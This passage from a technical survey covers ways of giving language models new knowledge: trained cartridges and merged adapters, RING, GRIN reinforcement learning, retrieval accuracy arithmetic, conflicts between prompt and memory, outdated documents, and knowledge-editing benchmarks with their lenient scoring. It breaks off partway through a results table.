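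Loading larger numbers of separately trained cartridges together did not work. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) trained a cartridge for each of 20 patient records. With only the right cartridge loaded, Qwen3 8B answered 73.6 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly. With all 20 loaded, it answered 26.0 percent correctly, worse than the 37.5 percent it scored with no records at all. The model had never learned to pick out one cartridge among many. Including other patients' cartridges in a quarter of the training examples raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8 percent. But this makes each cartridge less independent, and large collections still need a search to choose which cartridges to load.

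Joining adapters end to end keeps all their information, but the rank grows with every document, so four rank-8 adapters make one of rank 32. Averaging them keeps the rank at 8 but weakens each document's contribution. If five adapters point in perpendicular directions, their average contains each at a fifth of its original strength.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, measured these directions. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning were almost perpendicular, while those from hypernetworks pointed in much more similar directions. They therefore merged the documents' internal vectors in the hypernetwork, then generated a single adapter from the result. In tests with up to ten passages at a time, this worked better than averaging the finished adapters.

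### RING: searching inside the weights

Parametric RAG, an earlier method, stores each document as an adapter and uses an ordinary search engine to choose among the adapters. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) removes the search engine and puts the whole collection into one set of weights. It copies the feed-forward part of every layer and stores the new documents in the copy, leaving the original unchanged. A small router selects which of the two to use for each token.

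Training has three stages. Continual pretraining first trains a copy of the model on the documents. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers and for passages that match the original documents. Larger models with the documents in their prompts write the questions for the last two stages.

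Xu and colleagues tested RING on 170,000 news articles (342 million tokens) from June and July 2025. The table compares RING's accuracy, in percent, with that of full fine-tuning and of their best retrieval system, which fetched ten passages and kept the three that a second model ranked highest.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, English | Qwen3 8B, Chinese | Qwen3 14B, English | Qwen3 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
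| Full fine-tuning | 26.9 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| RING | 35.1 | 32.4 | 41.2 | 37.9 |
| Retrieval | 39.5 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 39.8 |

RING beat retrieval in only one of these four comparisons, but it started responding much sooner. With the 8B model in English, its response began after 0.4 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for retrieval. These times overstate RING's speed advantage, because it writes out a recalled passage of up to about 200 tokens before it answers. The model may also distort the passage, so a reader can't treat it as a quotation from a source.

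Without reinforcement learning, accuracy with the 8B model in English was 28.4 percent instead of 35.1. The documents were already in the weights before this stage, so it mainly improved the model's ability to use them.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a first correct answer

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the model writes N answers to a question, and each gets a reward R. The advantage of answer i is

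Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If the model has never learned whom Stern married, all N answers are likely to be wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

*From Memorization to Absorption* introduces GRIN (Golden-GRPO Injection), which adds a reference answer to the group. The model itself writes this answer beforehand, with the document in its prompt. GRIN also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With eight attempts and one reference answer, the advantages are:

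| Correct attempts | Reference answer | Each correct attempt | Each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 | – | −0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 − 5/9 = 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

The reference answer has the most influence when the model can't answer the question and none when it always can.

Adding the answer isn't enough by itself. LUFFY, an earlier method that also mixes in outside answers, multiplies their effect by the ratio between the current model's probability for each token and that of the model that wrote it. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the ratio is about 0.001 and the gradient almost vanishes. The reverse loss in distillation fails for much the same reason. GRIN drops the ratio and maximises

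A* log p(reference answer | question)

where A* is the reference answer's advantage. This is supervised fine-tuning with a weight that falls as the model improves. The actual reward is more detailed than 1 or 0, with partial credit for the right format and for words shared with the reference answer.

GRIN uses this method only in its last stage. Before that, the model writes simple questions about each sentence of the document and is fine-tuned on them. It then writes a broader set of questions for the reinforcement learning, with the whole document in its prompt.

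### BLANK and COUNTER

The paper tests GRIN on two new benchmarks. BLANK contains 776 documents about facts that Qwen3 4B hasn't learned, some of them from wiki pages created after its training. COUNTER contains 252 documents that contradict what the model has learned. To make them, the researchers asked Qwen3 4B to write an encyclopedia article on a subject, then had a Gemini model replace its names, dates and numbers with consistent alternatives. In one document, the game *Resident Evil Village* comes out in 2034 instead of 2021.

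Both benchmarks have three types of question. Single-fact questions need one sentence from a document, and multi-source questions ask for two to four separate facts. Inference questions require a further step, such as working out how old someone was when they took a job.

COUNTER also measures how often the old fact comes back. For fail@k, the model answers each single-fact question k times (the paper uses k = 5), and the question counts as a failure if the old fact appears in any answer. This is a strict test. If the old fact had an independent 5 percent chance of appearing in each answer, fail@5 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

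The table shows results for Qwen3 4B, in percent. Lower is better only for fail@5.

| Method | BLANK, single-fact | BLANK, inference | BLANK, average | COUNTER, average | COUNTER, fail@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.43 | 0.55 | 4.33 | 2.33 | 89.92 |
| Pre-instruction-tuning | 28.45 | 4.37 | 11.17 | 15.87 | 46.96 |
| Self-Tuning | 54.54 | 7.10 | 24.30 | 24.59 | 38.14 |
| GRIN with ordinary GRPO | 5.28 | 0.21 | 1.83 | 14.16 | 24.86 |
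| GRIN with LUFFY | 35.19 | 16.39 | 20.38 | 29.64 | 31.96 |
| GRIN | 52.49 | 31.69 | 35.11 | 43.65 | 24.05 |
| Retrieval | 69.50 | 39.34 | 40.03 | 38.60 | 8.93 |
| Document in the prompt | 76.54 | 36.61 | 49.32 | 57.54 | 2.52 |

Self-Tuning, which extends pre-instruction-tuning with more varied training questions, recalled single facts slightly better than GRIN. But GRIN correctly answered more than four times as many questions that required inference from the facts.

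Retrieval still did better on BLANK. GRIN's higher average on COUNTER comes mostly from multi-source questions, where it scored 34.37 percent and retrieval scored 7.34 percent. Retrieval scored low there because the search often missed some of the needed pages. Retrieval was also much better at keeping old facts out of the answers. But a low fail@5 doesn't prove that the model learned the new fact. Ordinary GRPO had almost the same fail@5 as GRIN but only a third of the accuracy, so many of its answers must have been neither the old fact nor the new one.

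### Method or data

*From Memorization to Absorption* concludes that the training method, not the data, is the key obstacle to using new facts. Its main evidence is that replacing GRIN's reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same questions lowered the average on BLANK from 35.11 to 14.11 percent. When the researchers trained the supervised baselines for up to 50 passes, the baselines' accuracy on COUNTER levelled off well below GRIN's.

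This is good evidence that the method matters when the data stay the same, and the distillation experiments on Kalamang and the medical papers support the same conclusion. But the supervised version was a weak baseline. It recalled only 27.57 percent of single facts on BLANK, about half as many as Self-Tuning. The paper says that the questions for the last stage favour coverage over quality, and that noisy questions would mislead supervised training.

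The test with 50 passes also leaves out the most successful supervised approach, which is to train on a large amount of new text written from the source instead of repeating the same text. EntiGraph and SPA trained on hundreds or thousands of times as much new text as their sources contained, and none of the baselines trained on rewritings at close to that scale. New text can help even when the loss function stays the same. When Cho and colleagues had the teacher write new answers throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set, the score on the medical papers rose from 0.399 to 0.464. GRIN has a similar advantage over its baselines because its model writes eight new attempts at every question on each pass.

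GRIN's lead also depends on the model. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRIN averaged 30.45 percent on COUNTER and Self-Tuning averaged 27.23 percent, a gap of about 3 points instead of 19. A fairer test of the claim would be to train a model with ordinary next-token prediction on several hundred differently worded versions of each BLANK document, then compare its score on the inference questions with GRIN's 31.69 percent.

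## Looking facts up at question time

In most of the tests above, a model did best with the right document in its prompt. Retrieval augmentation is meant to come close to that result by searching for the document each time someone asks a question. It can fail because the search misses the document, the model misuses it, or the document is out of date.

### From question to passages

A basic system works in five steps, the first two before anyone asks a question:

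1. It splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words.
2. It builds an index, a data structure that makes the passages quick to search.
3. When a question arrives, it scores the passages against it.
4. It puts the k highest-scoring passages in the prompt with the question.
5. The language model writes an answer.

Splitting text into passages can make a fact hard to find. If the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" ends up in a passage that doesn't mention *Oppenheimer*, a search for the film's editor may not find it.

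The standard way to score by shared words is BM25. For a question Q and a passage D,

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, D)(k₁ + 1) / (f(w, D) + k₁(1 − c + c|D|/L))

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5))

The sum covers the words w in the question. f(w, D) is the number of times w appears in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the store, and n(w) is the number that contain w. IDF (inverse document frequency) uses these two counts to give rare words more weight. The setting k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repetition of a word can add to the score. The setting c, often 0.75, controls the penalty for long passages.

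Suppose a store has 1,000 passages, "Stern" appears in 10 of them and "husband" in 50. The IDFs are 4.56 and 2.99. For the query "Stern husband", three passages of average length score as follows:

| Passage | "Stern" | "husband" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that Stern married Horacio Coppola | 1 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Describes Stern's photographs | 2 | 0 | 6.27 |
| Discusses another artist's husband | 0 | 3 | 4.69 |

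With k = 2, the system gives the language model the two useless passages and leaves out the one with the answer. If that passage had referred to Coppola once as her husband, it would have scored 7.54 and ranked first.

Vector search is meant to solve this problem. An embedding model, a network trained to give related texts similar vectors, converts the question and every passage into vectors q and d. The system ranks passages by cosine similarity:

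similarity(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

With vector search, a passage about a marriage can match a question about a husband. But passages about different people with similar lives can also have similar vectors, and there BM25 can use an exact match on a rare name. Many systems therefore combine the two methods. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) compared them in otherwise identical search agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for such agents. The agent scored 48.2 with vector search and 30.5 with BM25.

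### Which part limits accuracy

Let r be the chance that the search finds the right passage, u the chance that the model then answers correctly, and b its accuracy when the search fails. Then

accuracy = r u + (1 − r) b

Llama 2 7B's results on the film articles supply realistic values, u = 0.72 and b = 0.10. With these,

r = 0.4: accuracy = 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.35

r = 0.9: accuracy = 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.66

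The table shows how much a perfect version of each part would help.

| | r = 0.4 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| System as it is | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Search always finds the passage (r = 1) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Model always uses the passage correctly (u = 1) | 0.46 | 0.91 |

A developer whose search succeeds 40 percent of the time should improve the search first. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, a better search can add only six points, while a model that used the passages better could add 25.

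The formula also works backwards. On the BLANK benchmark, Qwen3 4B averaged 4.33 percent with no document, 49.32 percent with the right one in the prompt and 40.03 percent with retrieval. That implies

r = (40.03 − 4.33) / (49.32 − 4.33) = 0.79

This estimate is rough because it assumes that a failed search does no harm. In practice the system still puts k passages in the prompt, and they can mislead the model. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which, over 60 percent of the time, models abandoned an answer they knew after seeing a passage, even an irrelevant one. So b can be well below the model's closed-book accuracy.

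### Passages the search misses

New facts are the main reason to use retrieval, but they can be the hardest to find. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds questions from changes between two copies of the Wikidata knowledge base. One set covers changes in late 2021, which the tested models had probably seen in training, and another covers changes from May to August 2025. A single search that supplied up to three passages raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 20.9 to 52.8 percent on the 2021 facts, but only from 7.0 to 26.6 percent on the 2025 facts.

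The model's weaker memory of recent facts can't explain all of this difference. Its closed-book accuracy was 13.9 points lower on the 2025 set, but its accuracy with retrieval was 26.2 points lower. Since the formula multiplies b by 1 − r, a drop of 13.9 points in b can lower the total by at most 13.9 points. The search, the model's use of the passages, or both must also have been worse. *LiveSearchBench* suggests that search indexes have little coverage of rare and newly added subjects, though the 2025 questions may also have been harder in other ways.

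A weak search does much worse on questions that need several documents. If the search finds each document independently with probability r, it finds all n of them with probability rⁿ. For r = 0.9, this is 0.81 for two documents and 0.66 for four. For r = 0.4, it is 0.16 and 0.03. This helps explain why retrieval did so badly on COUNTER's multi-source questions. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated company documents, has a separate category for questions that require finding every relevant document.

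Sometimes the question doesn't contain the words needed to find the second document. A page that gives Horacio Coppola's birthplace may not mention Grete Stern, so a single search for "Where was Grete Stern's husband born?" could easily miss it.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A model may still answer from its weights even when the right passage is in the prompt. Studies differ widely on how often this happens. Jeripity Venkata attributes one disagreement to the quality of the passages. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in an existing passage but left in details that still fit the original name, and models kept their trained answer about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed them about 96 percent of the time.

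Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 questions, each with one confident but false sentence in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence presented as a new source that disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. In this second test, facts about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages were harder to override. The second test is closer to a chat in which a user disputes an earlier answer. An ordinary retrieval prompt is more like the first test, so a current model will usually accept a single clear passage.

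A model told to use only a passage, or only its own knowledge, still sometimes relies on the other. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from the passage alone. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its own knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. When they told it to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, accuracy was 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one.

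Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. But in Qwen3 14B, the way the question was put changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is" gave almost opposite results. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that the answer also varies with how authoritatively the text is framed. A single percentage for how much a model relies on its prompt is therefore a poor guide to how it will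 behave with another prompt.

### Outdated and contradictory documents

A model that readily accepts new documents will also accept outdated ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where an official answer had changed. In one, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine in 2024 that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval and added a genuine document from before the change.

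After seeing the outdated document, Llama changed 30 percent of its correct answers and Qwen changed 37 percent. The rates rose to 66 and 75 percent when the prompt told the models to follow the document. Newer and more knowledgeable models are also susceptible. In a smaller stress test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. The four open models followed up-to-date documents in the same format 97 to 100 percent of the time.

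Putting a date on each document had little effect on models' answers when Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 of the cases, showing the same document at two stated dates, one before the rule changed and one after. When the prompt also said when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. A search that also favoured recent documents and signs that one document had replaced another reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

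Deleting every old version isn't always an option, because an old customs duty rate is still the correct answer to a question about a shipment from the years when it applied. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025. The best of nine models averaged 68.5 percent. No model did better than 26.7 percent at recognising that the version in the prompt was the wrong one for the date the question asked about.

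Relevance scores don't solve this, because the old and new versions of a rule use nearly the same words and have similar vectors. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) reached the same conclusion about medical documents, and *HoH* (2025) found that outdated passages could do more harm than a search that found nothing relevant. A safer store records when each document stopped applying and which one replaced it, and gives the model that information along with the text.

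### Editing through the prompt

A store can also hold individual edits instead of documents, as in SCR and LightEdit. In-context knowledge editing (IKE), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts a new fact in the prompt with worked examples. Some examples repeat a new fact, some use one to answer a rephrased question, and some show an unrelated question with its usual answer. The model is supposed to imitate the pattern, and its weights stay the same.

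Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, argue that a model needs training to use such facts well. Their method, CoT2Edit, trains a model once to reason from edits in its prompt:

1. A stronger language model writes step-by-step solutions to questions that depend on an edit, from about 2,000 single-fact entries and 1,000 free-text ones. The researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
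2. Supervised fine-tuning on these solutions teaches the model the format.
3. GRPO then rewards correct answers and well-formed reasoning, using about 10,000 further examples. Successful attempts join the training data for the next round.
4. When a user asks a question, vector search finds the most similar stored edit, and the model reasons from it to an answer.

Adding a fact then only requires adding an entry to the store. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. The last column covers questions from the multi-step benchmark MQuAKE that relate to an edited fact.

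| Method | zsRE, edited | zsRE, paraphrased | zsRE, unrelated | MQuAKE, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 80.9 | 68.1 | 100 | 65.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 88.8 | 79.4 | 30.7 | 73.6 |
| CoT2Edit | 93.2 | 92.1 | 73.1 | 92.0 |

CoT2Edit's success rate on CounterFact edits fell from 93.6 to 55.1 percent without its training, so the training raised u in the accuracy formula. The MQuAKE result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2,000 single-fact entries came from that benchmark. CoT2Edit also changed many more answers to unrelated questions than IKE did. This may be partly because it adds the closest stored edit to the prompt even when that edit has little to do with the question.

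### Agents that search again

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. To find where Grete Stern's husband was born, it can first look up who he was, then search for Horacio Coppola's birthplace. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) contrasts this with the older retrieve-then-read design, which searches once and answers from the results. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), the prompt allowed one query per turn and as many turns as the model needed. The trained models searched about twice per question on average.

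Repeated search helps most with questions that combine several facts. On *LiveSearchBench*'s 2025 questions with several conditions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 27.0 percent with one search and 38.0 percent after Search-R1 training as a search agent. On single-fact questions, it scored 34.7 percent with one search and 29.3 percent as an agent.

Later searches also return fewer new results. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of one agent that received ten results per search. All ten were new on the first search, but on average only 7.6 were new on the second, 6.6 on the third and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. The agent's consecutive queries were too similar. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tend to alternate between substantially rewriting a query and repeating an earlier one.

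Current models do much better on fresh facts than these older, smaller ones. *LiveSearch* (2026) tests models on financial questions and stores each question as a program that looks up the correct answer in professional data every day. Over three days, 70 percent of the answers changed, so a memorized answer would soon be wrong. Six current models with general web search scored between 70.9 and 76.7 percent, which means they still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on *LiveSearchBench*.

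### Web search in a deployed model

Developers now combine a fixed training cutoff with search. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026) and lists June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic instructs the previous version, as used in its chat apps, to treat the end of June 2026 as the limit of its reliable knowledge. When someone asks about current events or officeholders, the model should give its latest information, warn that this may be outdated and point to web search.

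When web search is on, the model decides when to use it. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude searches for recent events, prices and details about people or organisations that may have changed, and answers questions about established facts from memory. It typically searches one to three times for a single fact and ten or more times for a comparison. Newer versions of the tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter the prompt. The answer cites its web sources, with up to 150 characters of the cited text.

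This arrangement depends on the model identifying which of its facts might be wrong. A question about today's share price obviously needs a search, but one about a photographer's marriage in the 1930s looks like settled history, so a model with the wrong name in its weights may answer without searching. The same can happen with a legal doctrine that a court overturned after 40 years. Developers can use the system prompt to encourage more searches, at a higher cost.

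### What retrieval costs

Some kinds of maintenance are much easier with retrieval than with training. A new document is available as soon as the system has indexed it. Deleting a document removes it from later searches, although the model may still produce the same facts if it learned them in pretraining. An answer can also cite its source so that a reader can check it, but the cited page may be outdated.

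The costs come with every question. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and bills the results as input tokens. Its documentation includes an example response about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, which used one search, 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens. At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Models overview*, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, this would cost

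6,039 × $0.000004 + 931 × $0.00002 + $0.01 ≈ $0.053

The search fee is less than a fifth of the total cost. Most of the rest is for text that a closed-book answer wouldn't need, and the search results are billed as input again on any later turns.

Caching reduces this cost when many questions use the same text. In October 2026, Anthropic cut the price of rereading a cached prompt with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 5 percent of the normal input price. Caching works better for a fixed company manual than for web results, which differ from one question to the next. It doesn't remove the wait for the search. In the RING experiments, a model using retrieval took much longer to start answering than the model that had learned the documents.

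## Tests for single edited facts, and how scoring inflated the results

Putting a fact into a model's weights would remove the need to search for it with every question. Papers on editing have often reported success rates close to 100 percent, but harder questions and stricter scoring have both lowered those rates, in some cases almost to zero.

### zsRE and CounterFact

zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) dates from 2017, and editing researchers later adopted it. Its questions each ask about one relation, such as which country a place is in, and *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) notes that people wrote the paraphrases. The question about London's clock tower in QAEdit's Stern entry comes from zsRE's set of unrelated questions.

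Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 zsRE records, each with a fact to insert, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME inserted 99.8 percent of the facts and ordinary fine-tuning inserted 99.6 percent. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was 24.2 percent before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after it for all seven editors. This part of the test can't detect much damage, because the unrelated facts are drawn from a huge range and rarely involve subjects similar to the edited one.

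Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to catch that damage. Each of its false statements comes with two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects and three openings for longer texts. The dataset uses false statements because earlier benchmarks often used new answers that the model was already likely to give, which made editing look easier than it is. One record changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and a suitable neighbour is another physicist, such as Robert Millikan. After MEND made this edit to GPT-2 XL, the model also gave medicine as Millikan's field.

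Editors that had seemed equally harmless on zsRE had very different effects on neighbours. Fine-tuning inserted every false fact into GPT-J, but the true answer remained more probable than the false one for only 10.3 percent of neighbours, compared with 78.9 percent after ROME and 83.0 percent before editing. Fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change raised that figure to 78.6 percent, but the edit carried over to only 47.9 percent of paraphrases.

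CounterFact's neighbours are other subjects with the same relation, so they don't test whether an edit damages other facts about Curie himself. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with another benchmark, EVOKE. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the model ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one on 72.9 percent of questions about a different relation of the same subject, up from 2.2 percent before editing.

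### MQuAKE

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models could use a new fact to answer a question that takes several steps. They linked two to four Wikidata facts into a chain, kept only the chains for which GPT-J could recall every fact, and had ChatGPT write three versions of a question about each chain. They then replaced one or more facts in each chain with false ones. The benchmark has 9,218 items with these false facts and 1,868 based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023.

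One item asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and worked for Pixar. The item then changes two facts: James Watt becomes the creator of WALL-E, and the University of Glasgow's headquarters moves to Beijing. The new answer is Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

The table shows results for GPT-J on the false facts, in percent. Zhong and colleagues applied the edits for one item at a time and counted the item as correct if the model answered any of the three versions correctly.

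| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J could recall every fact in the original chains but answered only about 40 percent of the questions correctly, so 40 percent is a fairer standard for the edited models than 100 percent. They still scored far lower. On the real changes, ROME inserted every fact, but the model answered only 0.3 percent of the multi-step questions correctly, or 11.3 percent when it wrote out its reasoning.

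Zhong and colleagues also developed MeLLo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the edits as text, has the model split a question into smaller ones, and checks each tentative answer against the closest stored edit. With GPT-J, it scored 38.9 percent when the store held one item's edits and 14.2 percent when it held the edits for 3,000 items.

Combining so many items made some of them conflict. If one item moves a university to Beijing, another item's answer may still assume that it is in Glasgow. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that such conflicts made 998 answers wrong in the usual 3,000-item subset. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024, so older results with many simultaneous edits aren't comparable with newer ones.

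A model can also reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore gives credit only if every intermediate answer is correct too. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the edited and unedited steps separately, which helps show whether a failure comes from one of the facts or from combining them.

### RippleEdits

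MQuAKE covers only one kind of consequence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) identifies six things to check after an edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits from facts recently added to Wikidata and 2,000 false edits, half about random subjects and half about popular ones. One false edit gives the musician Prince a sibling named Nicholas Carminowe.

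| Check | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Aliases | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
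| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only test questions whose answers the model already knew, so gaps in the model's other knowledge couldn't lower an editor's score. Average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND still ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Scores on questions that used an alias for the subject were at least 86.8 percent in every test. Logical generalization was much harder, especially for popular subjects, which have more facts that depend on the edit. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

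The best method was to begin the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. With LLaMA 7B, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points. But even GPT-3 scored only between 31 and 69 percent on logical generalization this way, partly because it often declined to answer. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits. The model had kept its original answer in only 20.5 percent of them. In 45 percent it said something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. ROME's edits often changed the model's answers about related facts without making them consistent with the new fact.

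RippleEdits uses handwritten rules for 54 relations, so it can check only the relationships its designers thought of. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* argues that side effects come mainly from similarities between a model's internal vectors, which may not match what people consider related.

### Rules from a knowledge graph

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generate the rules automatically. They start with 831 questions from MLaKE, a multilingual editing benchmark, and 961 from MQuAKE, and collect facts about their subjects from the DBpedia knowledge graph. A program called AMIE3 finds patterns in these facts, and a language model turns the patterns into new questions. One rule is

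spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

If an edit changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the benchmark requires her husband's nationality to change too. Spouses often share a nationality but don't have to, so a model that leaves the husband British loses marks without contradicting itself.

Low scores on the consequences of an edit are also hard to interpret, because the model may not have learned the edit itself. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on edits from MLaKE gave a word-overlap score of 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on facts that should follow from them, which looks like a clear failure to reason. But ROME got none of the edited MQuAKE facts exactly right in any of the three GPT-2 models, so its low scores on the consequences are weak evidence about reasoning.

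Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes individual neurons, scored higher on questions about the consequences of edits (14.3) than on the edited MLaKE facts (1.3). A likely explanation is that many of the generated questions don't depend on the edit, although Moteu Ngoli and colleagues see the result as a promising sign of generalization. One sample question, generated from a rule about pages that share a thumbnail image, asks for Carl Sagan's occupation. Automatic rules could make tests easier to build in new fields, but someone would need to check which answers an edit should change.

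### Four lenient scoring choices

Yang and colleagues, who assembled QAEdit, found that much of editing's apparent success came from four choices in how researchers scored it:

- **The prompt.** The test repeats the exact question used for the edit, with no other text. A real question often comes with instructions or other context.
- **Teacher forcing.** The test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, as in training.
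- **Length.** The test cuts the output to the length of the target answer and ignores anything after that.
- **Token match.** The score is the share of tokens that match the target, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit.

Suppose an edit to the Stern question has failed and the model, left to itself, answers "Walter Klein", an invented name. Suppose also that the model splits "Horacio Coppola" into four tokens. Under teacher forcing, the test might go like this:

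| Answer so far, supplied by the test | Model's next token | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Walter | Hor | No |
| Hor | acio | acio | Yes |
| Horacio | Klein | Copp | No |
| Horacio Copp | ola | ola | Yes |

The model scores 2/4, or 50 percent, although it would never give Coppola's name. It got credit for completing two pieces of a name, which it can do even if it hasn't learned whom Stern married. It scores zero when it writes its own answer and a judge marks that answer right or wrong.

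Even without teacher forcing, the other choices can inflate a score. "Horacio Klein" would match two of the four tokens if "Klein" were two tokens long. "Horacio Coppola and Walter Klein" would get full marks, because the test would cut it off after Coppola's name.

### QAEdit's results

QAEdit has 19,249 questions from three datasets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and edited the correct answers into the model, one at a time. They used six editing methods and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored the results with the usual editing test and with a more realistic one. In the realistic test, an instruction came before the question, the model wrote until it stopped on its own, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was correct.

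Average reliability on QAEdit fell from 95.6 percent under the usual scoring to 38.9 percent under the realistic scoring. Reliability also fell from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact, so QAEdit's new questions weren't the main cause of the drop.

Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3 8B to separate the effects of the four choices. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it. The scores are reliability percentages.

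| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
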